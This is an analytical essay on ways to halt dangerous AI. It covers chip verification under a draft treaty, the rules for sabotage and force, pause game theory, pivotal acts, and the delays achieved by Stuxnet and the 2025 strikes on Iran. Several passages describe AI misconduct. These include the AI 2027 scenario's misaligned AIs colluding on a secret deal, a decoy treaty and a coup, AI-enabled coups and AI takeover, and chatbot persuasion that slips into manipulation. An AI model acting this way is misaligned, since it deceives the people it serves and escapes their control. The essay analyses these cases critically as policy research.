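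Researchers largely agree on which tools to use. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and six include satellites. Ben Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is typical. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it combines inspectors and cameras with monitoring devices on and off the chip, a registry of chip locations and whistleblower protection. Only the MIRI draft requires owners to gather their chips into monitored facilities.

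Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to fail first at finding hidden chips as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They expect monitoring of declared sites to remain fairly effective, because inspectors check every chip there and can shut down the whole site if necessary. Tracking new chips should also work while production remains concentrated.

Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to conceal them, but detection becomes much harder below that size. That threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a state were hiding its chips,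 investigators would find it difficult to completely rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The gap matters because 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about three days, and 1,000 could do it in about a month. A government could therefore violate the agreement with a cluster far too small for satellites to find reliably. Finding such a cluster would depend on sales records and informants, both of which work better when a government is looking for chips in its own country than in a rival's.

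If inspectors track all new chips, the stock of hidden chips can't grow. AI chips usually last only a few years, so secret clusters would gradually wear out. The danger would be greatest in the first years of the agreement, especially if the research ban held. A single violation of the training limit wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence, since the limit is far below the size of today's largest runs. It was set low partly to provide a safety margin for violations.

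### When the draft allows sanctions, sabotage and force

A member that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the other would have to provide within five days. The suspicious member could then ask the Executive Council for an inspection of the suspected site. If the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

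| Response | When the draft allows it |
|---|---|
| Inspection of a suspected site | Credible information about dangerous AI activities, and consensus on the council |
| Sanctions | After the council finds a violation, or as a step before protective actions |
| Protective actions: cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes on AI hardware | Credible evidence that a state or group is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement |

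Members may take protective actions only as a last resort. Except in an emergency, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must publicly explain its targets and the conditions for stopping. That state may not use the threat as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The draft applies the same basic test to hacking a data centre as to bombing one, so only the proportionality requirement would favour hacking.

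The test is also broader than it sounds, because the definitions presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A secret training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would qualify, although many models released by 2025 were trained with more compute. Negotiators would probably want a higher threshold for military action than for an inspection.

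The draft's rules bind countries that never signed. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or let inspectors disable them. It would remain subject to protective actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues made the withdrawal terms unusually harsh to avoid a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

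The agreement would be hardest to enforce against its two leading members, the United States and China. Since the council needs consensus to order an inspection, either could block one of itself. The other could still act alone, because the draft lets any member take protective actions without prior approval. The council would review the action afterwards, but presumably the country that had acted could block a finding against itself.

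Between the two great powers, the agreement would ultimately depend on mutual threats, much as MAIM does. Those threats would be better informed, because both countries would receive everything the technical body learned, run their own verification and know in advance which limits the other intended to enforce. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a legitimate protective action, but it's hard to know whether a nuclear power would keep that promise if another bombed its data centre.

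### Sharing the power to switch chips off

A proposal from 2026 would deal with the veto problem by extending MAIM to many states. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few remote sites and continue to develop AI there under supervision. Members could remotely switch off the chips if a large enough minority, perhaps 30%, voted to do so. If everything else failed, for example because someone had captured the organisation, a state with suitable weapons could still attack a site.

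In a coalition of 100 countries, any 30 could stop a project, and neither the United States nor China could protect its own projects. By comparison, the MIRI draft allows remote deactivation but gives control to the Executive Council, where each member has a veto. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's clusters, but they leave it out of the text.

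Shared switches would let thirty governments stop a safe project, or threaten to, because of an unrelated quarrel. The switches would also have to resist tampering by the state that physically holds the chips, which requires security that engineers have yet to develop. And an organisation that keeps building more capable AI must recognise when to stop. Scher and colleagues want to halt early because they don't think anyone can. The larger coalition would therefore be better protected against cheating by one member, but less protected against a mistake that all its members made together.

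### Why states might join, and why they might not

Critics of a moratorium usually say that each country would rather keep racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues argue that this depends on how bad the country thinks a catastrophe would be. In their model, if there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is just as good) to 1 (winner takes all). Uncontrolled superintelligence does everyone harm C, which can be larger than 1. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe.

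Take two evenly matched states and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate. Their formulas then reduce to two conditions:

a state pauses if its rival also pauses: C ≥ 2.6 × W − 1

a state pauses even if its rival races: C ≥ 9.9 × W − 1

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), a joint pause is stable if each state considers catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Below that ratio, both race. Above a ratio of 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, each wants to pause only if it expects the other to pause too, so verification could be decisive. If losing were only half as bad (W = 0.5), the thresholds would fall to 0.3 and 3.9, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AI would make a pause easier to agree on.

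Anyone who takes extinction seriously will probably put C far above 8.9. The model implies that a government that does so should stop even if its rival doesn't, but no government has stopped. Either leaders think the risk is much lower than 15%, or they don't weigh outcomes this way.

A different problem arises when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states were equally careful. With W = 1 and C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause, but the laggard does best to race, because cutting corners is its only real chance of overtaking the leader. An agreement would have to offer the laggard something in return for pausing or make it likely to fail if it raced. The MIRI draft does a little of both by allowing members to use AI chips and threatening anyone who breaks the rules.

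The model has only two states, which make one choice each. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out a good deal, and they expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. Real governments also face elections, so a policy that serves the country over twenty years may not serve the party in power. The model also makes pausing more attractive than it would be under the MIRI draft. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. Under the draft, neither state would get superintelligence for what might be decades, and nobody can guarantee that it would be safe at the end.

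Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Opinion among voters and company leaders has shifted more clearly since then. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who properly understood even a 10% risk of extinction would act. They may be right, but the agreement would then depend on persuading those leaders. Verification can reassure a government that wants a joint pause and fears being cheated, but it won't persuade one that would prefer to race even if it knew its rival would comply.

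The drawbacks of an agreement are easier to see than the benefits. The United States would give up its lead, both countries would let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites, and investors in AI would lose a lot of money. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks to avoid a race that they think would end in disaster.

### Existing powers and the pace of diplomacy

Governments already have a few of the powers an agreement would need. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers give Europe some influence over foreign companies that want European customers, but they would have little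 effect on a company that trained a dangerous model elsewhere and kept it for internal use, or on a foreign government's secret project.

The United States has moved closer to controlling the chips themselves. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is stricter on remote access than the MIRI draft, which would let outsiders rent monitored chips remotely, although Scher and colleagues suggest a ban on such rentals as a possible addition. But the American rule is meant to hold China back, while the draft needs China as an equal partner. The same records of who uses which chips could serve either purpose, so Chinese officials may reasonably wonder which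 purpose American inspectors are pursuing.

International rules usually take much longer. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two more years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. That month, Christiano said in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia (2026). If he is right, an AI agreement that took as long as the Geneva talks would arrive about a decade too late.

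An agreement that begins with two countries should be quicker than one that needs most of the world, and the United States and China have begun to talk. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, then moving to binding limits. But under their timetable, registering every cluster would take two years after the agreement comes into force. Finishing within Christiano's three years would leave only one year for negotiation. The largest clusters would be monitored from the first day, though, so even a late agreement could remove much of the immediate danger.

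Fear can make diplomacy much faster. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as the kind of shock that has led rivals to cooperate deeply and relatively quickly. Less than a year later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. A hurried AI agreement might similarly cover big data centres and leave small clusters for later. But small clusters, unlike underground tests, would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

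## The view that it matters who acts and with whose consent

Critch argued in two essays in 2022 that a private company should leave the job of halting dangerous AI to others, even if it could halt it for as long as a coalition of governments could. In his view, even planning to do it alone would cause harm. The replies raised the question of who has agreed to the halt, which applies to every method of stopping AI.

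### Planning to shut rivals down

Critch asked readers to picture a laboratory that intends to build a safe AGI and use it to close every other project, perhaps without hurting anybody. For years beforehand, it has to recruit people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions find them hard to work with. The staff also come to distrust each other, because an "us against the world" attitude is hard to maintain in a growing organisation and a new colleague with ordinary opinions can look like someone who might betray the plan. If the laboratory obtains a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can stop them or defend themselves.

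Competitors learn from people who leave the laboratory that it is prepared to invade their property, and they have reason to fear for their own safety if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. Coming second now looks much worse, so each company takes more risks to come first. Critch's second essay adds that the laboratory's chief executive should be nervous, because employees who would do this to other companies for the greater good might one day slip out with a thumb drive and turn an AGI against their employer.

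Critch offered no data to support these predictions about how organisations behave. By his own account, the leading laboratories didn't seem to have such plans in 2022, yet they have raced anyway. So a race doesn't require hostile intentions, though they would plausibly make one worse.

One commenter thought a laboratory's initial attitude hardly mattered, since an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a bad pivotal act and into a good one. But that attitude affects hiring, fear and racing in the years before the AGI exists. The commenter also assumed that the AGI would be aligned, which is less likely if its builders were rushing.

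Critch accepts that humanity may need emergency weapons against AI hardware, for example if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely. He would rather have weapons that affect only hardware than rely on explosives or brainwashing, but he doesn't want AI companies to build the hardware weapons. Another reason for this, which he doesn't stress, is that a company with such a weapon would decide which of its competitors were dangerous and would profit from shutting them down.

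### The AI immune system

Critch still wants humanity to change course, but through a pivotal process that no single institution carries out alone. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of emitters would be ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents, using non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. Several companies and states would each design, build or install part of the network.

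He expects the process to be safer because the world would change piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier, since nobody would raise the alarm about one group's plan to remake the world. He grants that the coordination would be very difficult. He doesn't predict that it will succeed or insist that this particular system would be enough.

Yudkowsky replied by asking about the "world global dictatorship" that would operate the emitters and monitor every computer. He asked what violence it would use against countries that refused, whether it would kill leaders who opposed it, and whether it would stay friendly to its own citizens. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer.

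Somebody would have to deal with a country that refused, as he says. But governments that each ran the emitters on their own territory would not amount to a world dictatorship, any more than their police forces do. The network would have a gap wherever a country stayed out. Yudkowsky thinks a single gap would be fatal, but someone who thinks the rest of the world could contain a rogue AI in one country can accept a few gaps, and so needs much less force.

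A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems said that, as far as he knew, non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosives, so the network would be close to one that launches missiles. He asked what the network would do if it located a rogue AI in China or Russia, and suggested that a person should review every alarm. Another commenter doubted that the detectors could work well for long, because imprecise ones would either shut down harmless computers or miss rogue AIs, and precise ones would fall behind new AI unless engineers kept updating them. A rogue AI could also attack those updates.

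Even a low error rate could cause a lot of damage. If the network checked ten million AI agents a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise ten false alarms a day, and each might destroy someone's equipment. Someone would have to decide how many mistakes were acceptable, who paid for them and who approved the updates. Critch divides the construction among many institutions but doesn't explain who would make those decisions.

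### Whether acting alone is easier

Critch's critics can accept that a plan to shut down rivals causes trouble and still think it has better prospects than winning over governments. One of them pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Governments had seen frightening demonstrations and had plenty of regulatory ideas, but had not agreed on a worldwide ban. AI should be harder to ban, since its dangers are less obvious and it makes far more money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in American federal funding for the most dangerous work of this kind, but this falls far short of a worldwide ban.

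The same critic complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing the two approaches. The critic estimated that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how rivals would react. Multiple orders of magnitude means a factor of at least 100, and no chance of success can exceed 100%, so the estimate implies that governments have at most a 1% chance of carrying out an effective act together.

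Another reader asked what the laboratory would do after melting the chips, since every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild the factories. To make the act last, the reader argued, the laboratory's AI would have to be able to defeat all the world's armed forces, and the laboratory would then have to govern or persuade governments to follow its orders. Building an AI that could do this safely might be about as hard as solving alignment completely. The critic replied that an act need not provoke governments, and mentioned AI-driven propaganda as a possibility, though not a very good one. Propaganda would avoid a war, but it would do so by manipulating everybody.

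In a long reply under Critch's second essay, a defender of pivotal acts distinguished two meanings of "safer". A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may be less likely to cause a disaster itself without making humanity any less likely to suffer one. The defender compared this to the American drug regulator blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone but did much more harm through the lack of testing. The defender also feared that plans with many steps and participants would be slower and would hide their flaws.

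This defender put the chance that humanity would save itself through a pivotal process at about 2% to 5%, and an opponent in the same discussion gave the same figure for planned pivotal acts. The defender concluded that people should discuss both openly, since the less likely route might turn out to be the only one. That seems right and largely compatible with Critch's argument. Researchers can study pivotal acts in public without threatening anyone, but an AI company that prepares to carry one out threatens its competitors.

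### A political problem

Other critics object that a pivotal act treats a political problem as a technical one. "Do not build AGI" restricts what people are free to do. A majority can agree on such a rule and enforce it against a minority, or a minority with overwhelming power can enforce it against everyone else. If the world agreed to use a machine to enforce the rule, its use would be regulation. But a laboratory that builds the machine to impose the rule on everyone else has built a weapon, even if the machine kills nobody, and people don't like being threatened for their own good.

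One reply was that a pivotal act need not be unilateral, because a moratorium that lasts long enough is one too. Arbital's definition supports this, since it covers only the size of the effect and not who causes it. The objection is therefore to force without consent, and it partly applies to a treaty too. The MIRI draft would begin with the United States and China, which govern about a fifth of the world's people, and it would bind countries that never signed. Other countries could join, but most would do so after those two had settled the terms.

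Some plans would not force anyone to stop. Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic's approach to safety describes a proposed pause that would take effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. But a single refusal can prevent such a pause.

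### When persuasion becomes manipulation

One reader of Critch's first essay compared a pivotal act to getting gain-of-function research banned by releasing a harmless virus that would make people more willing to ban it. Another countered that a fairer comparison was a virus that would give everyone immunity to all other viruses. This reader thought releasing it would obviously be right, because so many people would die while regulators considered it.

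Releasing either virus would mean acting without people's permission, but releasing the one that alters their judgement would be worse, because they would need that judgement to object. People who find that they have an immunity they never asked for can still object and punish whoever is responsible.

Persuasion and manipulation differ in much the same way. A persuader gives people reasons that they can examine and reject, while a manipulator bypasses their judgement. A rough test is whether the method would still work if the audience knew how it worked. A truthful demonstration of a dangerous AI would pass. A campaign in which thousands of chatbots wrote to a senator posing as worried constituents would fail, even if every fact they cited was true, because the senator would also take the number of letters as a sign of how many voters were worried.

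AI can easily produce cases in between. A chatbot can search thousands of true statements for the few most likely to move a particular listener, and leave out everything that points the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people hardly noticed when a chatbot's claims were false, so a listener who feels well informed may not be. It helps if campaigners disclose that the speaker is an AI and who is paying for it. It also helps if their opponents can use equally good systems, as in court, where a lawyer selects the most favourable facts but the judge also hears from the other side.

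Manipulation would also make a long halt harder to sustain. Legislators who discovered the deception could repeal the law, and they would be less likely to believe the next warning.

### Disabling computers in secret

Secretly altering every GPU so that nobody can use it to build AGI, as in the variant that Barten reported, would do less damage than melting them all, since hospitals and film studios could go on using their computers. But the owners have agreed to neither, and the secrecy also keeps them from seeking redress. Someone whose chips have melted knows it, and can sue or demand an explanation. If a secret alteration causes a fault in a hospital's system, the hospital can't complain to whoever made the alteration, because it doesn't know its chips were altered.

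Disabling a computer is usually more acceptable than destroying it, but it becomes less acceptable if the saboteur never admits to it. Police also need secrecy when they tap a suspect's phone, and many countries deal with this by requiring a judge's approval beforehand. No judge has that role when one country sabotages another's computers, or when a company sabotages computers around the world. The MIRI draft requires a state to explain its protective actions publicly, which seems to rule out keeping them secret permanently.

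Owners could also consent in advance by buying chips with an advertised off switch. These chips can do much the same job as secretly altered ones, but buyers can read the conditions and governments can debate who controls the switch. The buyers' consent would still be rather weak, because so few companies make advanced AI chips that buyers may have no alternative.

### Who checks the monitors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined an extreme form of monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that if someone invented an easy way for almost anyone to cause mass destruction, civilisation would need policing that could reliably stop any individual or small group, and global governance strong enough to make reluctant states cooperate. In one illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI interprets the recordings and passes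 anything suspicious to human officers. Bostrom calculated that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the entire world for less than 1% of its GDP.

The MIRI draft proposes far less monitoring than this, covering large groups of chips and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. If algorithms improved until a home computer could train a dangerous model, governments would have to choose between giving up enforcement and moving towards something like Bostrom's tags.

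Bostrom warned of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a government builds a surveillance system for emergencies and someone later uses it for oppression. If the wrong people took control of a world government, it might be permanent, since no other country would be left to try a better way. But he also thought it risky to wait, because a surveillance system takes time to build and might be less dangerous if a government started it in calm conditions rather than in a crisis. As safeguards, he suggested that the system work only with the permission of several independent parties and that officials see only the information they need.

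He did not say whether the protection would be worth the danger. He did point out that his hypothesis was compatible with one dominant superpower imposing the whole arrangement on everyone else. So a system might protect civilisation without anyone's consent, and people who value consent need to argue for it on grounds other than protection.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, because governments could abuse its central control of AI infrastructure, its monitoring of training runs and its tracking of researchers. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They argue that the default without an agreement is far worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If that system were aligned, between one and ten people might control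 the most powerful technology in history.

This is a strong argument against carrying on as before, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would work. The United States and China would watch each other closely for secret AI projects, but neither would have much reason to protect the other's citizens. If one government accused a troublesome academic of banned research, the other country's inspectors might welcome the enforcement. Protection would have to come from domestic courts, journalists and legislatures, which are weak or absent in many countries.

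Monitors who can use powerful AI themselves are a greater danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power. Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems could do much of their work and might obey without question. A company planning a pivotal act needs an AI that will break into other people's computers when its leaders give the order. Such an AI would have to be trained to accept illegal orders, so it could also help with a coup.

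The plotters might not stay in charge, either. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it heavily and can't easily have other humans control it. A misaligned AI could then very easily take power for itself. A laboratory that carries out a pivotal act in secret runs the same risk, because it can't ask outsiders to check the AI it relies on.

### A treaty negotiated by AI

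*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has a "slowdown" ending in which humans survive and China and the United States make peace. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't recommend this ending and consider its alignment assumptions optimistic. But it combines sabotage, persuasion and a verified treaty, so it is a good test of how much consent matters when things otherwise go well.

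| Date in the scenario | What happens | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | The President effectively shuts down five American AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to the leading company, OpenBrain | The companies' leaders, in return for concessions |
| February 2028 | American AI agents slow China's project by 40% through cyberattacks | Nobody in China |
| July 2028 | An American and a Chinese AI make a secret bargain and write a decoy treaty to cover it | American leaders know about the bargain; Chinese leaders and the public in both countries know only the decoy |
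| 2030 | AI systems help protesters to overthrow the Chinese government | Many protesters, who presumably don't know that AI planned the coup |

The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, starts the negotiations. It privately admits to its American counterpart, Safer-4, that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China. The two divide up the resources of outer space, with most going to Safer-4. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more. They design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal and put it above any later order. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only this AI, and use standard international monitoring to check each other's progress.

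Inspectors can confirm that every new chip runs Consensus-1, but this monitoring doesn't protect China, because Chinese leaders don't know what Consensus-1 is really for. A government that lets AI design the enforcement system for a treaty therefore needs its own experts to understand the design, using tools that the same AI didn't build.

From outside, the arrangement also looks like one of Critch's pivotal processes, because two countries take part, each replaces the chips on its own territory, and the change is gradual. But two machines made the important decision in private. Dividing the work among many institutions isn't enough if they have no real say in what they are building.

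The ending is pleasant in many ways. The coup is bloodless, and free elections follow in a country that had none, which some readers may count as a gain in consent. Other countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is obviously under American control. The ending also involves persuasion, since OpenBrain's superhuman AI is released to the public in May 2028 with instructions to make people feel better about AI.

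An Oversight Committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials controls the American AI. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, so one member can't easily plot against the rest. Nothing similar protects the public from the committee as a whole. Kokotajlo and his colleagues leave open whether the committee eventually hands its power to Congress or keeps it permanently.

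*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes the future they would prefer. In this plan, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the years before then are spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

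An open agreement was possible in the earlier scenario too. China wants a mutual slowdown in December 2027, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither fully trusts the verification. Two months later OpenBrain's AI lists a compromise with China among the President's options, but he decides to try to win instead.

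## How long each intervention would delay dangerous AI

In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow China's AI project by 40%. That figure is a guess, since nobody has publicly documented one state sabotaging another's large AI project. The closest real case is probably Iran's nuclear programme, which its opponents have attacked with both software and bombs. Outsiders have published estimates of how long each attack delayed the programme, so the two methods can be compared by the same measure.

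### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that was part of a wider American and Israeli sabotage effort, apparently reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody must have carried the program in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly.

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz. Stuxnet took over the devices that set the centrifuges' speed. For 15 minutes it drove the motors towards 1,410 hertz, close to the point at which the aluminium rotors fly apart. About 27 days later it slowed them for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days the cycle started again. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

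Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly one in nine of the 8,692 the plant had at its peak. Officials close to the IAEA, which regularly inspected the plant, put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, so Stuxnet may have done about as much damage as a year of ordinary use.

Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were failing, and it stayed higher afterwards. *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* (Glaser, 2017) gives the increase as 80 to 120 kilograms a month. The plant was still producing far less than its designers intended, so the rise might have been larger without Stuxnet.

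Early estimates were that Stuxnet had set Iran back three to five years, but later ones, according to Glaser, reduced this to months. He quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who concluded in 2013 that Stuxnet had at best produced "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment. Glaser also says it damaged a fifth of the centrifuges, which implies a total of about 4,900, though he may have been counting only those in operation.

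Even the figure of 1,000 might overstate Stuxnet's effect. Albright et al. could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack, and bad manufacturing could explain some of the failures. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence circumstantial and argues that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran on balance.

### The air strikes of June 2025

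In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Estimates of how long this delayed Iran's nuclear program varied widely. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collected most of them within weeks, and Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* later reported the view of American intelligence agencies.

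| Source of the estimate | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, preliminary | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the whole programme |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | A "matter of months" | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again |
| American intelligence agencies | From 3–6 months before the strikes to 9–12 months after | Time Iran would need to build a bomb |
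| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years | Setback to the whole programme |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | "Years" | Time to rebuild the three main sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A country can resume enrichment in a small new plant long before it has rebuilt the old ones. Politics probably explains some of the remaining disagreement, since the governments that ordered the strikes wanted them to look successful. Still, CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* argues for taking Israel's view seriously because Israeli spies had penetrated Iranian institutions so thoroughly.

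The American intelligence figures seem the most useful because they compare the same quantity before and after the bombing, and they imply a delay of about six months. The bombs did far more physical damage than Stuxnet, but on these estimates both delayed Iran by months. Someone who thinks Stuxnet shows that software sabotage is too weak should have similar doubts about air strikes, unless they accept the Israeli estimate.

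The delay was short partly because Iran had already made much of what it needed. Inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. A second war in 2026 did not change the estimate of nine months to a year. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have the material. An AI company's equivalent is its trained models and algorithms, which are much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

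The comparison with Iran's nuclear program overstates the value of sabotaging AI in one respect. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and for as long as it holds back from building one, lengthening the time it would need gives other countries more warning. AI companies are already working as fast as they can, so any delay would start running out on the day of the attack.

### How fast a victim could replace its chips

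Attacks on data centres leave the chip factories running. Suppose a developer's computing power normally doubles every d months, and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If the developer had one unit before the attack, it would normally add 2^(t/d) − 1 units over the next t months. It is back where it started when these additions equal the loss:

2^(t/d) − 1 = f

t = d × log2(1 + f)

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. If a developer's purchases grew at that rate, it would need about five months to replace the lost computing power if it lost half its chips, and nine months if it lost all of them.

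This is also the length of the delay if the dangerous system needs only as much computing power as the developer had before the attack. If it needs K times as much, the developer would have had to keep growing anyway, and the attack delays it by

d × log2(1 + f / K)

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if the system needs the original computing power (K = 1) | Delay if it needs four times as much (K = 4) |
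|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.3 months |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 90% | 8.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 100% | 9 months | 2.9 months |

The delay shrinks because the loss is comparatively small once the developer has four times as much computing power. An attack therefore delays the dangerous system most if it comes just before that system would have been possible, while an early attack made as a precaution delays it very little.

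The nine-month figure is for sales, but the model uses the growth rate of total computing capacity. The two rates should be close if sales have grown steadily for long enough, and they are. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or doubled every 8.7 months. Epoch's earlier estimate, from January 2026, was a doubling time of seven months, which would shorten every delay in the table by about a fifth.

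At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the industry would add the equivalent of another 24 million H100s in 2026.

A bigger assumption is that the victim keeps buying its usual share of new chips. A rich victim might buy more. If OpenAI lost all its computing power, which was around 12% of the world's at the end of 2025, and then bought half of all new chips, it would recover in under three months. A country under sanctions would find it much harder to replace what it lost. A developer that had lost all its computing power and could buy only half its usual share of new chips would need 14 months to recover, and if nobody would sell to it, it might not recover at all. Sabotage therefore works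 much better when combined with control of the chip supply.

To hold computing power at a fixed level, an attacker would have to keep destroying as much as the factories added. That would be about 8% of the stock in the first month. Because the factories' output keeps growing, after two years it would be about half the stock every month.

### An untouched rival

Any delay to one developer matters only until another reaches the same point. If the attacker leaves a rival alone, the world gains whichever is shorter:

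time gained = the smaller of (the victim's delay, the rival's lag)

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, an attack that destroyed every American AI chip would delay American companies by nine months but delay dangerous AI worldwide by only about six.

China's lag had not changed much by 2026. In January, an earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that it had averaged seven months since 2023. Epoch's October figure for hacking, six to seven months, is also for a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. These figures compare released models, so the American lead could be longer if companies are holding back better ones. A follower can also learn from the leader's products, so it might slow down without a leader.

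An attack on a single American company would delay dangerous AI even less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index of AI ability in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Anthropic was therefore less than one OpenAI generation behind, and it was ahead in software engineering.

China is much further behind in hardware. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's biggest data centres, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If Horinger grew that quickly, it would take about 27 months to reach the present capacity of Colossus 2.

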